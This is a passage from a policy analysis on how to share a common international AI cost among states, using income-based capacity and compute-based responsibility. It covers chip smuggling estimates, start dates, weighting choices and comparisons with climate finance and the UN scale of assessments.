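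Smuggling explains a large part of the spread. The US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the compute in the country. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the total compute smuggled into China, one from the exporting side and one from the Chinese side. The first started with allegations from indictments and press investigations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that number for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, then raised it for undetected smuggling. It guessed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a figure informed by detection rates for tax evasion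 and corporate fraud. This gave a median of 530,000. The second estimate multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each one handles and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, for a median of 700,000.

Other researchers have reached similar results. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and called this an extrapolation from known cases (CNAS 2025). The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk extended CNAS's figure and Epoch AI based its model of the Chinese end of the trade on CNAS's method.

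A rough calculation connects the ownership figure with the location figure. The 300,000 H100-equivalents in the allegations equal about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself. That puts the legal and domestic total at about 1.2 million, or 6% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Adding an estimated 660,000 smuggled gives 1.86 million, or about 9%. Across the range of the smuggling estimate, China's share is between 7.5% and 14%.

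The base case's 10% seems to include at least some smuggled chips, because legal imports and chips made in China would give only about 6%. Epoch AI's summary of the location data does not settle the question, since it mentions the chips China makes itself but not smuggled ones. Trade records also suggest that some are included. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A method that uses the importer's records would place the servers missing from Malaysia's export records in China. But the location estimate also runs into 2026 and may count chips that foreign companies operate in China, and either could account for part of the gap between 6% and 10%.

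If the 10% excludes smuggled chips, China's share of responsibility should be about 13%, which adds 1.5 percentage points to its share of the burden. The extra three points would come from the shares of the countries where the chips are now recorded, probably Malaysia and Singapore, and perhaps the United States. The base case keeps 10%.

Counting rented compute would raise China's share further. US rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in foreign data centres, subject to checks on the customer and the intended use. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of both its ownership and its smuggling estimates, and estimates based on location count it toward the country where the data centre stands. The total amount is unclear.

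### Host, owner and user

The datasets do not settle which state should be responsible for a chip that is located in one country, owned by a company from a second and rented by customers in a third. Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in the United Arab Emirates with 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Customers in the European Union use half of it, customers in India 30% and customers in China 20%. The table gives the percentage points of world responsibility that each state would bear.

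| | Charged to the host | Charged to the owner | Charged to the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| United States | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| European Union | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The choice hardly matters for the United States, since one point of responsibility is about 1% of its final share, but hosting this single site would raise the Emirates' share of the burden from about 0.3%, based on capacity alone, to about 0.8%. Plans for the Gulf are far larger than the example. Epoch AI's cluster list includes a one-gigawatt site for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2029, with very roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The Emirati company G42 is building the wider campus and will operate it with several US companies, so even ownership would be hard to assign.

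There is a case for charging the state that hosts the chips, the state of the company that owns them, or the state of their users. The host grants the permits, supplies the electricity and can send inspectors. The owner takes most of the profit and chooses its tenants. The users decide what the chips do. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the nationality of firms from the location of their activity and find that the two often differ. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one activity takes place in Switzerland, while Vietnam has one position through its firms and four on its territory. They add that neither connection by itself gives a government control, which is a reason for caution about charging a state for chips it only hosts.

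Hosting records can also be wrong. In one case in Epoch AI's smuggling database, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites, which include data centres in Malaysia. The rest allegedly went to China, though this remains unproven. If they did, an index based on import records would hold Malaysia responsible for computing power it does not have.

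Climate policy has a similar dispute about factories. Production-based accounting, which governments use for their national inventories under the UN climate convention, assigns emissions to the country where the factory is. Consumption-based accounting assigns them to the country where people buy the finished product. When a Chinese mill makes steel for a car sold in Germany, the emissions belong to China under the first method and to Germany under the second, and neither method assigns them to the mill's owner. Assigning compute to the host of a data centre corresponds to production-based accounting, and assigning it to the users corresponds to consumption-based accounting.

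User accounting is not yet possible for AI. Trade statistics record steel shipped across borders, but there is no customs record of a request to a data centre abroad. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks only ownership, and most leading developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a dataset on use, but by company rather than by country.

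Even with perfect data, somebody would have to define the user. OpenAI rents most of its chips from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle and serves hundreds of millions of people around the world. If OpenAI is the user, the responsibility stays in the United States. If the people typing the questions are the users, much of it moves to other countries, including some that are poor and have no say in how OpenAI trains its models, which seems a bad result for an index meant to spare poor countries.

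The base case assigns responsibility for compute to the country that hosts it, because customs data measure compute by host country. A permanent rule would need a better method for small states with large foreign-owned data centres, such as splitting responsibility between host and owner.

### Whether compute measures harm

A critic could reject all these measures on the grounds that using compute is not the same as causing harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it and for whatever purpose, but the effect of an hour on an AI chip depends on what the chip is used for. The hour might go into training a model that can find security flaws in power stations, or into recommending holiday videos.

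Most compute goes to ordinary services. Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, including 10% to 15% used by OpenAI. The rest went to systems that rank posts and advertisements, cloud customers, smaller language models, and work on images, biology and robotics. By outside estimates, about half of Meta's compute served its ranking systems in mid-2025. These numbers are rough because nobody knows how many of the chips sold were already running.

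Risk also depends on what a model can do and how well its developer controls it. Two companies could use the same compute for training, and one could test its model for months while the other released its model the week training ended. The index would give the first company no credit for testing, and would assign it more responsibility because testing also uses compute.

Supporters of a compute measure can reply that compute is the best-measured proxy available. Chips are physical objects, few companies make the advanced ones, and they cross borders with paperwork. Capability, safeguards and expected harm have no agreed unit, and each government would choose the test that suited it. Compute is also a cause of capability. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the American compute advantage over China at about nine to one and argues that this advantage increasingly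 translates into speed, because more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel. The same chips could also run AI workers across the economy or for the armed forces.

The fact that compute is easy to measure only partly justifies using it to measure responsibility. Compute indicates how much a state's companies could do, so it is closer to a measure of potential risk than a record of damage. A country's stock of chips is also a form of wealth, so this approach to some extent counts rich countries' wealth twice, once as capacity and again as responsibility.

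Yet the objection is a bigger problem for the principle than for the shares. If ordinary services take up the same fraction of compute in the United States and in China, removing them from both leaves the ratio between the two unchanged. The error mainly affects countries with an unusual mix of uses. A European country whose data centres serve banks and online shops, and which trains no large models, could fairly object that its share is too high. The objection should also weaken over time if the leading developers' compute keeps growing faster than the world's. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's compute and kept growing that much faster than the total, they would use about 80% of it within five years.

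### Alternatives to counting all compute

Counting only frontier training would answer the objection most directly. The 18% of responsibility that now falls on the rest of the world would shrink to almost nothing, since the United States and China do nearly all of this training. If the two kept their present ratio of 72 to 10, the American share would rise to 88% and the Chinese share to 12%. But the ratio would depend on how frontier training was defined. Epoch AI's list of the five developers with the most compute contains no Chinese company, so a definition limited to those five would give the United States 100% and China nothing. Few developers publish their training compute, so negotiators would be arguing over a definition that nobody could check. Either way, the European Union, India and the Emirates would owe only what their incomes require.

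Another option is to count recorded incidents, such as cyberattacks by AI agents or serious failures of AI systems in hospitals. This would measure harm directly, but the count would depend on who records the incidents. A company that investigated its own failures and published them would add to what its country owes, while a country with a censored press and no reporting duty would appear almost blameless. The American share would probably rise, partly because of disclosures that deserve praise. Including incidents would be fair only after states had agreed on compulsory reporting and on how to compare one large incident with a hundred small ones.

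To reward careful companies, the index could subtract the compute that a state's companies devote to testing and safety research before it calculates the shares. If that compute were 5% of the American total and zero elsewhere, the American share would fall from 72% to 71%, and China's would rise from 10% to 10.4%. To bring the American share down to 60%, the credit would have to equal 30% of the world's compute, or about two-fifths of the compute installed in the United States. A credit of ordinary size would therefore change the shares little. A larger one, which counted each hour of safety work several times, would give companies a strong reason to relabel ordinary product testing as safety research.

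## How the start date moves the shares

The base case counts compute from 2022, but a negotiator could propose an earlier or later start date. This choice has been contentious in climate talks, because most American emissions since 1900 came before 1990 and most Chinese emissions came after. The start date matters much less for AI, because the world's stock of AI compute has grown so quickly that chips more than two years old make up only 9% to 16% of it.

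### Why old compute hardly counts

Let f be the fraction of the cumulative total that predates the start date, E a state's share of that earlier part, and L its share of the later part.

share of the whole total = f × E + (1 − f) × L

change from dropping the earlier part = L − [f × E + (1 − f) × L] = f × (L − E)

The state's responsibility share therefore moves by f times the gap between its earlier and later shares. If f is 10% and the gap is 20 percentage points, the responsibility share moves by 2 points. Responsibility has half the weight in the base case, so the state's share of the common burden moves by 1 point.

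The growth rate determines f. If the total grows by a factor of g each year, the total n years ago was 1/gⁿ of today's. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, estimates that world AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The total two years earlier was therefore about 9% of the latest one, so a 20-point gap moves a state's share by 1.8 points.

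The compute of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too, and the stock from two years earlier will equal 16% of the current total.

| Start date | f at 3.3 times a year | Move with a 20-point gap | f at 2.5 times a year | Move with a 20-point gap |
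|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year ago | 30% | 6.1 points | 40% | 8.0 points |
| 2 years ago | 9% | 1.8 points | 16% | 3.2 points |
| 3 years ago | 3% | 0.6 points | 6% | 1.3 points |
| 4 years ago | 1% | 0.2 points | 3% | 0.5 points |

Sales records give the same result as the growth rate. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates total about 1.57 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2023, or 9% of 17.1 million. The true figure is a little higher because the estimates omit Google's chips before late 2022 and those of Amazon, AMD and Huawei before 2024.

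The gap between the American shares of new and older compute is probably smaller than 20 points. The United States received 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, and 72% of all compute added since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which implies that about 38% of the mid-2026 stock was less than six months old. The American share of the older stock must then have been about 68%, which is 10 points below its share of the new compute. Starting the count in January 2026 would raise the American share of responsibility from 72% to 78%, and its share of the burden by 3 points.

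The sales estimates give a rough minimum for China's share, since they leave out smuggled chips. Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market and Huawei's own chips made up about 11% of the compute sold in 2023 and 7% in the first nine months of 2024. China's early share would have to be about 30% to produce a 20-point gap with its present 10%.

### Five possible dates

Each of the following dates has some argument behind it:

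- **2012:** a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and set off the modern growth of the field.
- **2020:** language models became the main kind of large AI model.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the public learned what such models could do.
- **November 2023:** the United States, China and other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause serious harm.
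- **2025:** the first International AI Safety Report appeared in January, much as the first report of the UN's climate panel did in 1990.

The table applies three measures to these dates. The chip column gives the fraction of the end-2025 stock that came before each date. It includes about 200,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips from before 2022, inferred from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's installed compute grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019.

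The training column adds up Epoch AI's estimates for 25 models disclosed by mid-2025 that each need at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. One of them, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training, so its estimate is preliminary. The last two columns use Epoch AI's running count of models above 10²³ operations, up to September 2025.

| Start date | Chips sold before it | Training compute, US / China | Large models since, US / China | China's share of the two countries' models |
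|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | about 0% | 90% / 7% | 320 / 169 | 35% |
| 2020 | 0.2% | 90% / 7% | 320 / 169 | 35% |
| November 2022 | 2.5% | 90% / 7% | 306 / 165 | 35% |
| November 2023 | 8% | 90% / 7% | 242 / 133 | 35% |
| 2025 | about 40% | 99% / 1% | 103 / 61 | 37% |

The first three training figures are identical because the oldest model in the list is GPT-4, from March 2023. Adding earlier models would hardly change them. The compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and Epoch AI puts growth for frontier language models at about a factor of 5 a year since 2020. At those rates, all training before November 2022 comes to about 2% of the total. Moving the start date to November 2023 removes only GPT-4, which is also about 2%.

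The 2025 start date is different because only about five months of data follow it. It excludes about a third of the listed training compute, and because the American share of that third was only 72%, the overall American share rises by 9 points. This result is fragile, since one model, xAI's Grok-3, accounts for more than half of the compute since January 2025, and the only Chinese model listed from then is Huawei's Pangu Ultra. The list also leaves out Chinese models just below the cut-off, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, and has no compute estimates for eight large American ones. Where Epoch AI inferred training compute from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

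The start date would affect the shares less with a longer record, because the compute from before January 2025 is a fixed amount and becomes a smaller fraction of the total with every new model.

### Counts of models

Model counts depend more on the start date, because a small early model counts for as much as a huge recent one. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) lists 32 known models above 10²³ operations by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, doubling each year. Training compute grew at least twice as fast. In the American and Chinese totals above, 23% of the models and 8% of the chips came before November 2023, and 66% of the models came before 2025.

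Even so, changing the start date moves the shares only slightly. China released about 55 large models for every 100 American ones in 2023, 49 in 2024 and 60 in the first nine months of 2025. Its earlier and later shares are so close that even a large f has little effect. If China's early share had been 20 points lower than its later one, a 2025 start date would have raised its share by 13 points.

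Epoch AI selects notable models for their influence or performance. Stanford HAI's count of them fell from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Of the 802 notable models since 2014, 34% came before 2020 and 88% before 2025. For chips, the figures are 0.2% and about 40%. Negotiators would therefore have reason to argue about a 2020 start date if the index used notable models, but not if it used chips.

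### The same choice for carbon

Athanasiou and colleagues calculated climate shares for 2025 from three start dates, with a $7,500 threshold and equal weights. They chose 1850 because fossil-fuel emissions became significant around then and because no plausible data go back further. A 1950 start keeps the period within living memory and avoids some of the changes in national borders. Serious negotiations began in 1990, but Athanasiou and colleagues found that date hard to defend because the drafters of the climate convention could hardly have meant 1990 when they wrote of "historical" emissions.

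*Who Should Pay?* (Beynon 2023), a paper from the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, multiplies a country's cumulative carbon dioxide emissions by its income per person. The levels of its shares are therefore not comparable with those of Athanasiou and colleagues, but the changes in the shares are.

| Start date | Source | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | Athanasiou and colleagues | 30.5% | 11.2% |
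| 1950 | Athanasiou and colleagues | 29.7% | 11.5% |
| 1990 | Athanasiou and colleagues | 27.7% | 13.8% |
| 1900 | Beynon | 50.6% | 5.1% |
| 1979 | Beynon | 46.9% | 7.8% |
| 1990 | Beynon | 46.3% | 9.1% |

A later start date lowers the United States' share and raises China's in both sets of results. In Beynon's results, China's share rises by nearly four-fifths when the start date moves from 1900 to 1990.

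In Beynon's emissions data, about 44% of the world's carbon dioxide since 1900 came before 1990. The United States emitted 31.5% of the earlier emissions and 18.7% of the later ones, so starting the count in 1990 instead of 1900 lowers its share by 0.44 × 12.8, or 5.6 points. China emitted 5.5% of the earlier emissions and 21.9% of the later ones, so its share rises by 7.2 points.

These gaps of 13 and 16 points are smaller than the 20 points assumed for compute. Carbon and compute differ in f because the cumulative carbon total grew by about 2.6% a year after 1990, whereas compute has grown by 150% to 230% a year. A negotiator could discard 44% of all AI compute by proposing a start date only 8 to 11 months in the past.

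### When the date would matter

Slower growth would make the choice of start date matter more, but only for dates near the slowdown or after it. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in chip sales is still falling, but these signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. CNAS (2026) reports that chip production now limits how fast companies can add compute, and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

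Suppose that the stock reaches 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, after sales of 32 million that year, and that sales then stay level. By the end of 2036 the total would be 372 million, and 40% of it would predate a start date of January 2030. If sales instead kept growing 2.5 times a year, that share would be 0.2%. A start date of 2022 or 2024 would still make almost no difference, because less than 1% of the total would predate it.

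Early training runs arguably deserve more weight because they opened the way for everyone else. If the weight of compute doubles with each year of its age, the weighted total grows by a factor of only 1.25 a year when the real stock grows by a factor of 2.5. Compute more than two years old would then make up 64% of the weighted total, and a 20-point gap would move a share by 13 points.

There is also a case for the opposite adjustment, discounting older compute, because algorithms improve and an hour of computing now produces a more capable model than it did in 2022. Climate researchers disagree about a similar question. Some discount old emissions, arguing that each new tonne does more damage when the atmosphere already holds more carbon, while others weight every tonne equally. In Beynon's results, a 3% yearly discount raises China's share from 7.8% to 9.3% with a 1979 start date. The same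 discount would have almost no effect on shares of compute, because compute grows so much faster than emissions.

An index could assign responsibility for each major advance, regardless of how much compute it took. The first two models trained with more than 10²³ operations were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which the London company DeepMind published in 2017. According to Epoch AI, they used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. They would make up well under 0.1% of the training compute in the table above, so no index based on compute would register them.

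If states instead agreed on a list of ten breakthroughs, two by DeepMind in 2017 and eight American ones after 2020, Britain would have 20% of the responsibility with a 2012 start date and none with a 2020 start date. The shares would also depend on whether the index assigned DeepMind's work to Britain or to the United States, where its owner, Google, is based. The choice among more recent start dates would again matter little, at least for the split between the United States and China, because American developers have produced every model at the frontier of capability since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

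## How the two shares move with the weights

With equal weights on capacity and responsibility, the United States would bear about 46% of a common AI burden and China about 15%. The two countries have almost the same capacity, 19.5% and 19.4% of the world's, but the United States hosts 72% of the compute and China 10%. The American share therefore depends heavily on the weights given to capacity and responsibility.

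The calculation also needs compute shares for the other states, but the summary of Epoch AI's location data gives figures only for the United States and China, which leaves 18% for everyone else. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart from a Japanese bank that draws on Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, puts the European Union below 5% and all the remaining countries at 5%. The calculation here uses 5% for the Union and, as a placeholder, 1% for India, leaving 12% for the remaining countries. With equal weights, each percentage point of compute moves a state's share of the burden by half a point, so an error in these assumptions has a limited effect. If the Union held half of the 18%, for example, its share of the burden would be 13.2% instead of 11.2%.

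### The combined shares

The equal-weight shares are half of each state's capacity share plus half of its compute share:

United States = 0.5 × 19.5 + 0.5 × 72 = 9.75 + 36 = 45.75%

China = 0.5 × 19.4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.7 + 5 = 14.7%

European Union = 0.5 × 17.4 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.7 + 2.5 = 11.2%

India = 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.75 + 0.5 = 2.25%

Everyone else = 0.5 × 40.2 + 0.5 × 12 = 20.1 + 6 = 26.1%

The table repeats the sum for six weights. Some columns miss 100% by a tenth because of rounding.

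| Weight on capacity | 0% | 25% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.0% | 58.9% | 45.8% | 40.5% | 32.6% | 19.5% |
| China | 10.0% | 12.4% | 14.7% | 15.6% | 17.1% | 19.4% |
| European Union | 5.0% | 8.1% | 11.2% | 12.4% | 14.3% | 17.4% |
| India | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Everyone else | 12.0% | 19.1% | 26.1% | 28.9% | 33.2% | 40.2% |

"Everyone else" includes Nigeria, Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates. If none of them hosts a measurable amount of compute, under equal weights Nigeria and the Emirates would each owe a share of about 0.3% and Ethiopia about 0.0004%. The Emirates have 11 million people and Nigeria has 238 million, so the average resident of the Emirates would owe more than 20 times as much as the average Nigerian.

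A state's share changes with the weight according to the gap between its two components:

change in share = change in weight × (capacity share − compute share)

The gap between the capacity share and the responsibility share is 19.5 − 72, or −52.5 points, for the United States, 9.4 for China, 12.4 for the European Union and 2.5 for India. Moving ten points of weight from responsibility to capacity therefore takes 5.3 points off the American share and adds 0.9 to the Chinese one. China gains less than a fifth of what the United States loses, and more than half goes to countries outside these four. China's share still nearly doubles between the two ends of the table, which is a large change for whoever has to pay it, though small beside the American one.

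Cutting the weight on capacity from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the American share of the AI burden by 21 points, from 30% to 51%, compared with 2.3 points in the climate index. In Baer and colleagues' climate tests, only Russia was notably sensitive to the weight. Its share went from 1.9% to 2.9% because it had high emissions for its income. The American share of the AI burden is sensitive for a similar reason, since the United States has high responsibility for AI relative to its capacity.

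### Which other choices matter most

The weight is one of several choices negotiators would have to make. The next table compares these choices by changing one at a time, with equal weights in all but the two rows that vary the weight. Most rows use inputs from earlier sections, but two need further assumptions.

The earlier calculation at market exchange rates covered only the United States, China and India. A rough world total can be estimated by assuming that capacity at market rates is three-quarters of capacity at purchasing power parity (PPP) for the European Union and the other advanced economies, and a third for everyone else, as it is for China. This gives a total of about $83 trillion, of which the United States has 33.9%, China 10.7% and the European Union 21.9%. If the true total were 10% higher or lower, the American share of the burden would change by less than two percentage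 points.

For compute by owner, the table keeps Epoch AI's figure of 5% for Chinese companies. It uses an assumed 80% for all American owners, to allow for those outside the five largest cloud companies, and keeps the other countries in their present proportions to one another.

| Choice changed | United States | China | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 45.8% | 14.7% | 11.2% | 2.3% |
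| Weight on capacity 25% | +13.1 | −2.4 | −3.1 | −0.6 |
| Weight on capacity 75% | −13.1 | +2.4 | +3.1 | +0.6 |
| Frontier training only (88% US, 12% China) | +8.0 | +1.0 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Incomes at market exchange rates | +7.2 | −4.3 | +2.2 | −1.7 |
| Compute by owner | +4.0 | −2.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Large clusters, May 2025 | +1.5 | +2.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| No threshold | −2.5 | +0.1 | −1.8 | +2.4 |
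| Threshold of $7,500 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Threshold of $15,000 | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The choice of weight affects the United States' share far more than any other choice. Restricting responsibility to frontier training and converting incomes at market rates each change the share by seven or eight points, and ownership has a smaller effect. The threshold makes little difference unless negotiators abolish it.

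For China, the choice of exchange rate matters more than the weight. Market rates cut its share by 4.3 points, almost a third. The method of counting compute ranks second, since the ownership and cluster figures lead to final shares five points apart. Part of that gap comes from how a single dataset is treated. Epoch AI gave China 15% of cluster performance in May 2025. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, an unofficial site that uses the same source, gives China 10.8% and the United States 77.6%, counting only 482 existing clusters with confirmed locations and performance. The two figures for China would lead to shares two points apart.

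The choices that matter most for India are different again, because its share depends mainly on income. Removing the threshold doubles its share to 4.6%, and using market exchange rates cuts it by three-quarters, to 0.5%. For the European Union, the weight has the largest effect and a frontier-only measure the second largest.

These choices also affect one another. A change in a state's capacity affects its share in proportion to the weight on capacity, so the exchange rate has no effect at a weight of 0% and twice the tabulated effect at 100%. At market rates, China's capacity share (10.7%) is nearly the same as its compute share (10%), so China would owe between 10% and 11% whatever the weight and would have no reason to argue over the weight. The American share would still range from 34% to 72%, depending on the weight.

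### The product formula on the same data

With equal exponents, Baer and colleagues' original product is the square root of capacity times compute. For the United States, that is the square root of 19.5 × 72, or 37.5. The figures for China, the Union, India and everyone else are 13.9, 9.3, 1.9 and 22.0. Dividing each of the five figures by their total, 84.6, gives the shares.

| Equal weights | Average | Product |
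|---|---|---|
| United States | 45.8% | 44.3% |
| China | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| European Union | 11.2% | 11.0% |
| India | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Everyone else | 26.1% | 26.0% |

The average and the product give nearly the same shares for large states that have both income and compute, but they differ for small states. Without AI data centres, the Emirates would owe 0.3% of the burden under the average but nothing under the product, however rich their residents were.

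The product also sharply raises a rich state's share when it builds its first data centre. Suppose the Emirates went from no compute to 0.1% of the world's total, about 20,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Their share would rise by 0.05 percentage points under the average, but from zero to about 0.27% under the product, more than five times as much. This would give a small rich state a strong reason to keep its AI work abroad.

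A region's share can also depend on whether it is counted as one state or several. Baer and colleagues wrote that their indicator gives the same total either way, but this is true only if every part of the region has the same ratio of responsibility to capacity. They assumed such a fixed ratio inside each country, but it does not hold between countries. Their published share for the European Union, a sum over its 27 members, was 26.6%. Applying the same formula to the Union's combined capacity and responsibility gives about 26.9%, a difference too small to matter for the climate.

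The effect of splitting a region into its members can be much larger for AI, because data centres cluster in a few places. In a hypothetical case, member states with a fifth of the Union's capacity host four-fifths of its compute. Treated as one state, the Union has a product of 9.3. Treated separately, the two groups of members each have a product of 3.7, for a total of 7.5, and the Union's share of the burden drops from 11.0% to 9.0%. If all the compute were in one member with 2% of the Union's capacity, the share would drop to 1.7%. Splitting a region can only lower its total or leave it unchanged, so the Union would gain by negotiating as 27 states, and every other party would pay more. Under the average, the Union's share is 11.2% however its members are grouped.

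The "everyone else" row has the same flaw. It combines more than a hundred countries into one, which overstates what they would owe under the product formula. Since poor and small states are a main reason for using this kind of index, the average is the better formula for AI.

The Center for Global Development uses a different kind of product, which has a much larger effect. Beynon multiplied emissions by income per person without reducing the exponents, so someone with twice the emissions and twice the income of another person owes four times as much, compared with twice as much under Baer and colleagues' product. Beynon and Wickstead (2024), in *Climate Finance*, compared this approach with a plain average of emission and income shares on the same data. Switching from the product to the average raised China's share from about 7% to 19%, and the share of countries outside the 23 developed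 states that the climate convention obliges to provide finance from 23% to 53%.

Multiplying compute by income per person in the same way would give the United States between 82% and 88% of the AI burden, depending on income per person in the countries that host the remaining 12% of compute. China would owe about 4%. Few governments would negotiate from a formula with that result, though a strict reading of "those who are rich and did it should pay" supports it.

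### Arguments for each side of the weight

Baer and colleagues favoured capacity to protect poor countries with high emissions. In an AI index, the same concern applies to countries that host foreign-owned data centres. At equal weights, a middle-income state with 0.5% of world capacity and 3% of world compute, most of it foreign-owned, would owe 1.75%, while a rich state with 1% of capacity and no AI data centres would owe 0.5%. The weight on capacity would have to reach 86% before the two owed the same. Anyone who thinks this is wrong has a reason to raise that weight, or to stop counting all the compute in a country as its responsibility.

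A second argument for capacity is that it is easier to check. Statistical offices publish national incomes every year by agreed methods, whereas compute figures come from one research institute's reading of customs data. It is reasonable to put less weight on the compute figures, particularly where a government can influence them by withholding records.

The argument for responsibility is that those who create a risk should pay for it. An American company that trains a dangerous model exposes people in Kenya and Portugal who had no say in the decision and may gain little. If Kenya and Portugal paid according to their incomes alone, they would subsidise the company's risk-taking. In the climate literature, ODI, a British think tank, preferred to use responsibility alone, measured by cumulative emissions, arguing that past emissions already reflect income and population. This reasoning transfers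 badly to AI because compute is a poor stand-in for income. The European Union has 17.4% of world capacity but perhaps 5% of compute.

A charge on compute would discourage its use only slightly at any plausible scale. If states shared a fund of $10 billion a year, with capacity and responsibility weighted equally, an extra percentage point of the world's compute would cost a state $50 million. By comparison, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and one per cent of that is $10 billion. The fund would have to be many times larger before its charges influenced how many chips anyone bought. Fairness is therefore a better argument for a high weight on responsibility than discouraging compute.

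The choice of weights depends largely on what the money is for. Compensation for damage, such as repairing hospitals after an attack by AI agents, is close to liability, which favors giving responsibility more weight. Research that anybody can use is closer to an ordinary public good, which states usually finance by ability to pay, so it favors capacity. The only argument for equal weights is that both principles have defenders and neither has won, and a state could consistently want different weights for different funds.

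### What each state would prefer

A state acting only in its own interest should want more weight on capacity if its compute share exceeds its capacity share, and more on responsibility if it does not. The United States is the only large party whose compute share exceeds its capacity share. It would owe 19.5% based on capacity alone and 72% based on responsibility alone. China, the European Union, India, Nigeria and Ethiopia would all owe the least based on responsibility alone, with Nigeria and Ethiopia owing nothing.

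The Emirates would favour more weight on responsibility until their share of the world's compute exceeds their capacity share of about 0.54%, and more weight on capacity after that. The one-gigawatt site planned in Abu Dhabi for 2029 may well take them past that point, depending on how fast the world's compute grows in the meantime.

In climate finance, rich countries often negotiate together, and putting more weight on income raises what they all owe. In Beynon's results, the United States and China each owe about 20% when only emissions count, and the American share rises to 47% when income is included. In AI, including income lowers the American share and raises everyone else's, so European finance ministries would, unusually, be on the same side as China and India.

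If every government could also choose its own definitions, about 85% of the burden would be assigned to no one. The United States would choose capacity with no threshold and owe 14.6%. China, the European Union, India and the rest would choose responsibility alone, count only training by the five developers with the most compute, all of them American, and owe nothing.

### Shares in use elsewhere

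The United Nations already divides a common cost, its regular budget, among almost all states according to their capacity to pay. To set each member's percentage in the scale of assessments, the General Assembly starts from national income, averaged over several years and converted mostly at market exchange rates, and subtracts an allowance for foreign debt. If a country's income per person is below the world average, the Assembly reduces its assessable income by 80% of the percentage shortfall. A country at half the world average thus receives a 40% reduction, and richer members cover the difference. Every member pays at least 0.001% of the budget and at most 22%, and least developed countries pay at most 0.01%.

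For 2025 to 2027, the UN scale puts the United States at the 22% maximum, China at just over 20% and India at about 1.1%. The US and Chinese rates are close to their shares under the AI index with all the weight on capacity (19.5% and 19.4%), but this is partly a coincidence. The UN uses market exchange rates, at which the index gives China only 10.7%. China's UN rate is higher mainly because the UN adjusts for low income using national averages, and China's average is close to the world's, so the UN deducts little. The index instead exempts the first $11,000 of every resident's income in every country.

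The low-income adjustment also does not account for inequality within countries. Under the UN method, two countries with the same average income get the same discount, even if one has a wealthy elite and the other has none. The UN minimum is useful, however, for shares that are too small to collect, such as Ethiopia's 0.0004% in the AI index, which is less than half of that minimum.

The regular scale has no term for responsibility, but the peacekeeping scale has something similar. The five permanent members of the Security Council pay more for peacekeeping than their regular rates because they have a special responsibility for peace and security. The surcharge pays for discounts to poorer members. A similar surcharge on the states with the most compute would be cruder than a new index but easier to explain to diplomats.

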